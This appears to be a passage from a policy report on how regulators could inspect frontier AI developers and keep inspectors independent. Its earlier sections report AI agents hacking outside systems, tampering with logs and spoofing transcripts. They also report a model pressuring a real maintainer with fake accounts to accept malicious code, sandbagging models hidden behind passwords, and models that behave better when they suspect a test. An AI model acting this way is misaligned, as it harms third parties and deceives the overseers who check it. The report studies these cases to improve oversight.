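Neither method can prove that nobody has already stolen the weights. Logs without suspicious transfers are weak evidence that nobody has, and only for the period and systems they cover.

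### What happened in an incident, and who knew

After an incident, inspectors would mainly read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because nobody had realised that the transcripts containing it came from tests with internet access. Staff identified those transcripts in August while putting files together for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

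Preparing for an outside examination uncovered an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. The incident occurred three months before the earliest one the company had announced in July.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No human team could have read that many transcripts, so inspectors would also need AI help. They would do better to use another company's model, since Anthropic used one Claude model to judge the behavior of other Claude models.

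OpenAI's case shows why the inspector should decide which period to examine. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, so an inspector would have wanted to read everything from then on.

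METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's. Most public information about who saw which alert comes from OpenAI itself. To check it, an inspector would need the staff's messages, the incident tickets and separate interviews with the people on call. Messages are timestamped, so inspectors could usually establish who had received a warning. It would be harder to establish whether they read it properly or understood it, and the inspector would have to weigh one person's recollection against another's.

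### The UK's replay of an incident

Transcripts show what a model did, but often not why. AISI has investigated the reasons further than anyone else, after an incident during its own testing.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

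One possible explanation was an honest mistake, which more information would have corrected. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident:

1. They stopped the original transcript just before a key moment. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they produced such a summary for that point.
2. They edited the summary to add facts, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
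3. They let the model continue. It had no internet access, and a simulator made up realistic responses to its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the maintainer was real and whether an attack was allowed.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But while carrying out the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three out of 25 samples. So a lack of information wasn't the main cause of the attacks.

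Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most, and all the invalid arguments they saw, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

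They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises to see whether other models had the same problem. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in between 0.3% and 8%, while the remaining two never did.

A regulator could use the same method after an incident, but it would need extensive cooperation from the developer. AISI had the original transcripts, the same model, the model's full written reasoning and permission to run it without safeguards. METR and Redwood could not have used the method at OpenAI because they couldn't query the main model.

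Even with all this, Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell what in the model's training caused the behaviour, because they had no information about the training. They also relied heavily on the model's reasoning and its answers to questions, and no one can independently check that either is sincere.

### Searching a model for something hidden

A model might have an aim or ability that its answers and transcripts don't reveal. Researchers have planted such aims and abilities in models to test whether auditors can find them.

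Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send requests through an API failed.

AISI and others tried something harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. One team prepared five models. Two of them would do badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people then had to say which were which:

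| What the auditors could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models, read transcripts and examine the internals | 160 person-hours | 1 out of 5 |
| Also retrain the models | 80 more person-hours | 2 out of 5 |

In the first round, the auditors accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they judged only one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. Examining the models' internals exposed one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell which signals to trust.

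Retraining worked better than the score suggests. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter much to an inspector who only wants to find out what a model can do, because brief retraining is a good way to do that without having to prove sandbagging.

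The experiment was deliberately hard for the auditors, because the first team built its models to fool them. Only one team of auditors took part, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a general success rate. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, especially if it wrote out its reasoning.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good test results hard to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

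Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and always behaves well when it does, but breaks the rules in 10% of the others. It would break the rules about four times in 1,000 test runs, a rate of 0.4%. If it rarely suspected a test during ordinary work, its rate in that work would be close to 10%.

Nobody knows whether real models behave like this, but the replay study gives some reason to worry. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated exercises. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

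A bad result can also mislead. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the model usually stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was at stake. The researchers accept that this may explain some of its behaviour but remain concerned. I expect most regulators would share their concern, since the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

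Inspectors have an advantage over testers because they can read transcripts of ordinary work that an agent did before anyone planned an inspection, when it had less reason to suspect a test. The agent may still have suspected one, since Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work.

### Whether the model and the records are genuine

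Inspectors who test a model need to know that it is the one the company uses. To help confirm this, they can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the model on the company's working servers. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the model's weights produces a completely different code.

Inspectors still have to trust the server that reports the fingerprint. Secure computing environments are meant to solve this by having the chip certify which software and model it is running, while hiding the contents from unauthorized people. Some chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues warn that unsolved technical problems remain. Meanwhile, inspectors can put recorded requests from real users to the model they have been shown and check whether its answers are similar to the recorded ones.

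Records raise the same doubt, and either the company's staff or AI agents might alter them. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* relays a finding that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An inspector therefore can't assume that an agent's transcript accurately records what it did.

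A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The company also sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour or so, so that no one can rebuild the whole chain without being caught. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents. This method can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything, so the logging has to run somewhere that agents can't reach.

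Companies also have to keep the records long enough. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so under a rule that let developers delete transcripts after six months, the evidence could already have been gone. A duty to preserve records should also cover the model, since AISI could replay its incident only because Mythos 5 was still available. A sensible minimum would be a year of transcripts, alerts and permissions, along with every model version involved in a reported incident.

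Records held outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills or a victim's logs, are still the best check on all of this. However, a cloud provider usually doesn't know what its chips were computing.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

These are rough judgements. They assume that inspectors have legal access, that the company has kept its records, and that it isn't mounting an elaborate deception:

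| Subject | In days | In months | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Which ones staff and agents regularly use | Which ones small teams use, from computing records and interviews | Whether a well-hidden model exists |
| **Computing power** | Whether the declared jobs roughly add up to the total | What the largest jobs did, by repeating parts of them | What every chip did, from tamper-proof hardware |
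| **Promised tests** | Whether they ran, when, and on which version | Whether the results hold up when inspectors repeat them | Whether passing them means that the model is safe |
| **Monitoring** | Whether it was on, and how staff responded to alerts | What share of staged faults it catches | What share of unforeseen misbehaviour it catches |
| **Weights** | Who can read them, and whether the company watches outgoing data | How well the defences withstand hired attackers | Whether someone has already made a secret copy |
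| **An incident** | The main events, and who received a warning | How the model behaves in a replay, and what staff understood at the time | What in the training caused the behaviour |
| **Hidden abilities and aims** | Only obvious ones | What the model can do after some retraining | Whether it is deliberately hiding something |

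## Regulatory capture and the independence of inspectors

An inspector who is able to find a fault at an AI developer may still choose not to look for it, or may leave it out of the report. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or auditor comes to favour the interests of the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribes, and officials who have gradually adopted a company's point of view may sincerely think they are being fair.

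### How inspectors lose their independence

Money is the most obvious cause. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose the client by writing a damning report. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and always loses a client by writing a damning report about it. If the auditor is caught writing a false report, it loses its licence and all *n* clients. If the probability of being caught is *q*, the auditor loses one client by being honest and an average of *q* × *n* clients by lying, so honesty is in its financial interest only if *q* is above 1/*n*. That threshold is 1% for an auditor with 100 clients and 50% for an auditor with two. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so AI auditors will tend to have few clients and will need close checking.

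The prospect of a future job can have a similar effect on officials. Those who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to annoy it. The pay gap strengthens that hope, since Thomas's plan for an AI regulator assumed salaries of about $1 million for engineers. But ambition can also make inspectors stricter, because a company may want to hire someone who found problems that others missed.

Inspectors also depend on the company for information. Outside reviewers have so far worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on terms the companies accepted, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. An official with the legal power to demand documents may still need the company's engineers to explain them.

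Familiarity gradually weakens inspectors' independence. Those who see the same people every week come to like them and get used to their faults. An inspector who is alarmed in the first month by an alert that goes off every night has come to see it as normal by the tenth.

### Where each kind of inspection is exposed

Deterrence depends on the chance of an inspection, *p*, and the detection rate, *d*. Capture can lower either of them.

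In a triggered system, officials decide whether a signal warrants an inspection, so they can lower *p* for a company they favour by doing nothing. People outside the agency may never learn that a signal arrived. A government can also raise *p* for a company it dislikes by treating a trivial report as a serious one.

A fixed inspection schedule removes that choice, but if the same inspectors return every year, familiarity may gradually lower *d*. A lottery also fixes *p*, and an official who wanted to spare a company would have to overrule the draw, which should leave a record. Once inside, though, inspectors can still ignore a fault or describe it as minor.

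The European Commission already treats developers that have signed the Code of Practice more gently than those that haven't. According to Christoph, under its guidelines signatories will receive more trust, and other companies can expect more requests for information. Rewarding cooperation is reasonable, but signing the Code is only a promise to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

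### Private auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, where the same researchers also tested extra inspections. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The board certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

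Plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about $800, but plants paid about $500 on average, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, put about half of 473 plants under a different system for two years:

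- **Assignment.** A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- **Pay.** The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- **Rechecks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned up to 50% more than the least accurate ones.

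Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. In their summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old system had reported only 7% of plants over the limit for particle pollution, when 59% actually were.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, which suggests that the new incentives changed how the same auditors behaved. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

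The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce each other. Auditors who were paid more but not rechecked could still take bribes as well, and if rechecks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get rehired.

The Gujarat reform is encouraging for AI because it didn't depend on unusually honest people. But it relied on pollution readings, which another engineer could check by measuring again. An AI regulator could recheck an auditor's statement that a company's monitoring covered every hacking test, but could not recheck in the same way an auditor's opinion that the company's risks are low. Assigning auditors by lottery also requires enough firms to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas AI might have three or four, some with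 ties to the company being audited.

The FRONTIER bill is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one, because the biggest developers would hire their own verifiers from a licensed list. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accountants. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but don't settle on one. Given the results from Gujarat, a central fund that developers pay into would be the obvious candidate.

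### State and federal bank supervisors

Government officials can be lenient too, even when no company pays them. State and federal supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered American banks, every 12 or 18 months. They use the same rating scale, which covers capital, loans and management, among other things. Because the law fixes the schedule, neither can time its visits for when a bank is doing well.

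Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rota to compare federal and state supervisors. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, their main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners rely most on their own judgement.

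State supervisors' leniency probably did harm. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state supervisor had been much more lenient with it than the federal one. These are correlations, so other differences between states may explain part of them.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state officials were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy, and where their agencies were short of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that officials were lenient because they were corrupt or wanted jobs at the banks.

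Both of those causes could affect AI regulation. A national AI regulator is in much the same position as a state bank supervisor, because its government wants the jobs, the tax revenue and a lead over rival countries. The European Commission has less reason to be lenient with American developers, though they may suspect it of bias against them. The finding about jobs is less reassuring for AI, because the gap between public and private pay is probably much wider in AI than in small American banks.

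Taking turns also made supervision less strict than it had been when state and federal regulators both oversaw banks in every period. If California and a federal agency ever share the oversight of AI developers, they would do better to inspect together than to alternate.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, stations inspectors at power plants full-time. NRC's *Benchmarking* counts 119 of them at 57 sites. The inspectors know their plants better than any visitor could, but they spend years among the people they oversee, so the agency limits how long they can stay at one plant.

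That limit has doubled since the 1980s. It was five years in 1983, when GAO published *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*. GAO thought moving inspectors helped keep them objective, but the NRC expected the moves to cost inspectors money. GAO recommended finding other ways to assess objectivity, and the NRC adopted some. The limit rose to seven years in 1997, when inspectors were becoming less experienced and more were leaving each year (NRC, 1997). It rose to ten in September 2025 because the agency was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

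NRC staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. They had also asked several other agencies, and none was worried about the problem. The most similar agency, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, had dropped its limit on how long inspectors stay at one site in 2022, and most of the Energy Department's site representatives spend their whole career at one facility. These responses show that agencies find rotation inconvenient, but they are weak evidence that it is unnecessary, because an agency whose inspectors had grown too friendly might not notice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had found that the NRC's guidance on rotation contradicted itself, which could help create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

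Better data are available for restaurant inspections. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that in Florida's records from 2003 to 2010, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had inspected it before. Part of the gap arose because restaurants learned what their usual inspector cared about and fixed those things first. After allowing for differences between inspectors, new inspectors still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time.

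The restaurant study ruled out capture as the explanation, so rotating inspectors can help even when all of them are honest. An AI developer could learn an inspector's habits just as a restaurant does. If the inspector always asks about network access and never about permissions, the company may keep good network records and neglect permissions.

But an inspector needs months to understand a developer's systems, compared with an hour for a restaurant kitchen. Staggering inspectors' terms can preserve that knowledge while bringing in fresh attention. If two inspectors each serve four years at a company and start two years apart, every newcomer joins someone who already knows the company. A triggered inspection is also a good time to bring in outsiders, because the regular inspectors may have missed the fault. The NRC does this for its most serious investigations.

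### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, authorises certain Boeing employees to carry out certification tasks on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that this arrangement contained "inherent conflicts of interest" and that these employees had on several occasions failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems.

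Boeing also kept important test results from the FAA. In a simulator, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's new flight-control software activated by mistake. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* called the FAA's review of the aircraft, whose crashes killed 346 people, "grossly insufficient".

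Some of the FAA's own experts objected. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) relays the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing". Rotating inspectors or paying them better would not have helped much, because the problem was with the managers above them. An AI agency would need a rule that lets managers disagree with an inspector's finding but not remove it from the file.

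The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued some of these certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the findings on quality were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and in July 2026 the FAA gave the task back to Boeing (FAA, 2026).

An AI regulator could compare its own inspectors with a developer's internal auditors by having them work alternate weeks. But this test was easy for Boeing, which presumably knew whose week it was and that its future authority depended on the result. The test also concerned how well Boeing built each aircraft, whereas the fault behind the crashes was in the design of the software, which the FAA had approved years earlier.

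### Finding independent experts on AI

Almost everyone who can examine a frontier model has worked for a developer, been paid by one, or depended on one for access. Strict independence rules could therefore leave an agency without qualified inspectors.

The European Commission's rules for the outside experts who evaluate models on its behalf are looser than those of the EU's medicines and food agencies, as described by Uuk:

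| | Experts on AI models | Medicines agency | Food safety agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How far back the rules look** | At least 12 months, for contracts | 3 years | 5 years |
| **What counts** | Contracts with any developer, and shared owners, managers, staff or resources | Jobs, consultancy and advisory roles, even unpaid ones | Jobs, consultancy, investments, research funding, patents and other interests |
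| **What follows** | The Commission takes it into account | The agency restricts who may serve | Experts must declare the interest |

After Uuk criticised its draft, the European Commission tightened it in one respect by requiring experts to declare their interests. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on those grounds only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This high bar is useful because developers could otherwise easily remove their toughest examiners.

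Uuk accepts that the pool of experts is too small for strict rules today. Until August 2028, he would let experts come straight from a developer because their experience is valuable. After that, he would exclude anyone who had a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous year. Starting now, he would also bar experts from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment. The Commission's articles on experts contain no such waiting period.

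Unlike a ban on past jobs, a ban on future jobs doesn't exclude anyone who is qualified today, but it can still discourage experts from taking part. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would give up a lot of income for an evaluation that might last a month, so the Commission would probably have to pay experts for the waiting period or limit the ban to the company they had examined.

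The Commission's own staff are also few. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Officials without the time or skill to check a company's account have to accept it, which has much the same effect as capture. In the study of banks, too, supervisors with few resources were more lenient.

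In the United States, the FRONTIER bill would have GAO report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry. It would be useful for those reports to include the share of each auditor's income that comes from its largest client, and the number of its staff who leave for a developer they had examined. The bill would put a new Commerce Department official in charge of the whole system, but it provides no money, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official without a fixed term or a Senate vote. Such an official would find it hard to pursue a company with friends in the government.

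### Two accident investigators

An agency can also lose its independence by ceasing to exist. In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious computer break-ins, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The board existed only under an executive order and had no power to compel evidence. Despite these limits, in 2024 it produced a thorough report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, identifying the failures that had let the attackers in.

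In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board by memo while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The government has not revived the board. The companies could benefit from the decision even if they had no part in it.

The NTSB has lasted for almost 60 years under presidents of both parties. Congress set its duties and subpoena power in law, so no department can abolish it by memo. The law can't guarantee independent leadership, since the president can now dismiss the heads of such agencies, but it keeps the investigations going whoever leads the agency.

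The NTSB doesn't write or enforce aviation rules, so after a crash it can criticise the FAA as freely as it would a manufacturer. Australia's review of the Medicare breach lacked that independence, because Services Australia, which had been slow to find OpenAI's warning, helped to run it. An agency that ignored a warning is badly placed to investigate why nobody acted on it.

### Making officials explain themselves

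The particular weakness of triggered inspections is that an official can ignore a signal without leaving a record. To create one, the law could list the serious signals and require an inspection after each one unless a named official signs a written explanation for not inspecting.

Written reasons for not inspecting help only if somebody reads them. Officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already record why they don't inspect, but they often give no proper justification and almost never publish their reasons. Each year, an outside body should therefore read a random sample of the decisions not to inspect, including the confidential ones.

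The EU imposes part of such a duty. If a firm's complaint about a model has led to formal proceedings, the European Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. But this doesn't protect complaints that haven't led to proceedings, so an official who wanted to help a developer could ignore the complaint before any were opened.

Publishing the number of signals and inspections for each company would help reveal both favouritism and harassment. Suppose two developers each produce ten similar signals, and the agency inspects one developer eight times and the other once. If the agency had chosen which nine signals to follow up at random, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the agency would need to explain it. If each developer had produced only three signals and the agency had followed up three of the six at random, all three inspections would fall on the same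 developer 10% of the time. Because there are so few developers, it would take years to collect enough signals, and reviewers would have to read the individual decisions in the meantime.

The agency could assign inspectors by lottery from those without a conflict of interest, to keep companies from requesting friendly inspectors or ministers from sending hostile ones. A second team could repeat part of the work without notice, as in Gujarat. This would cost more than a single inspection, but the second team could check only questions with definite answers, such as who received an alert and when.

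Uuk also wants the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, and to let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence. Publishing the findings makes it harder for an agency to overlook them if the same fault recurs.

Inspectors need somewhere to take complaints when their own managers block them. In 2025 the NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings about nuclear plants. It did not substantiate the complaint, and it found cases in which the supervisor had first disagreed with an inspector but later agreed. It also noticed that a plant had still not dealt with one of the disputed problems. The office saw no safety concern in this, and NRC staff agreed to check the problem at a later inspection.
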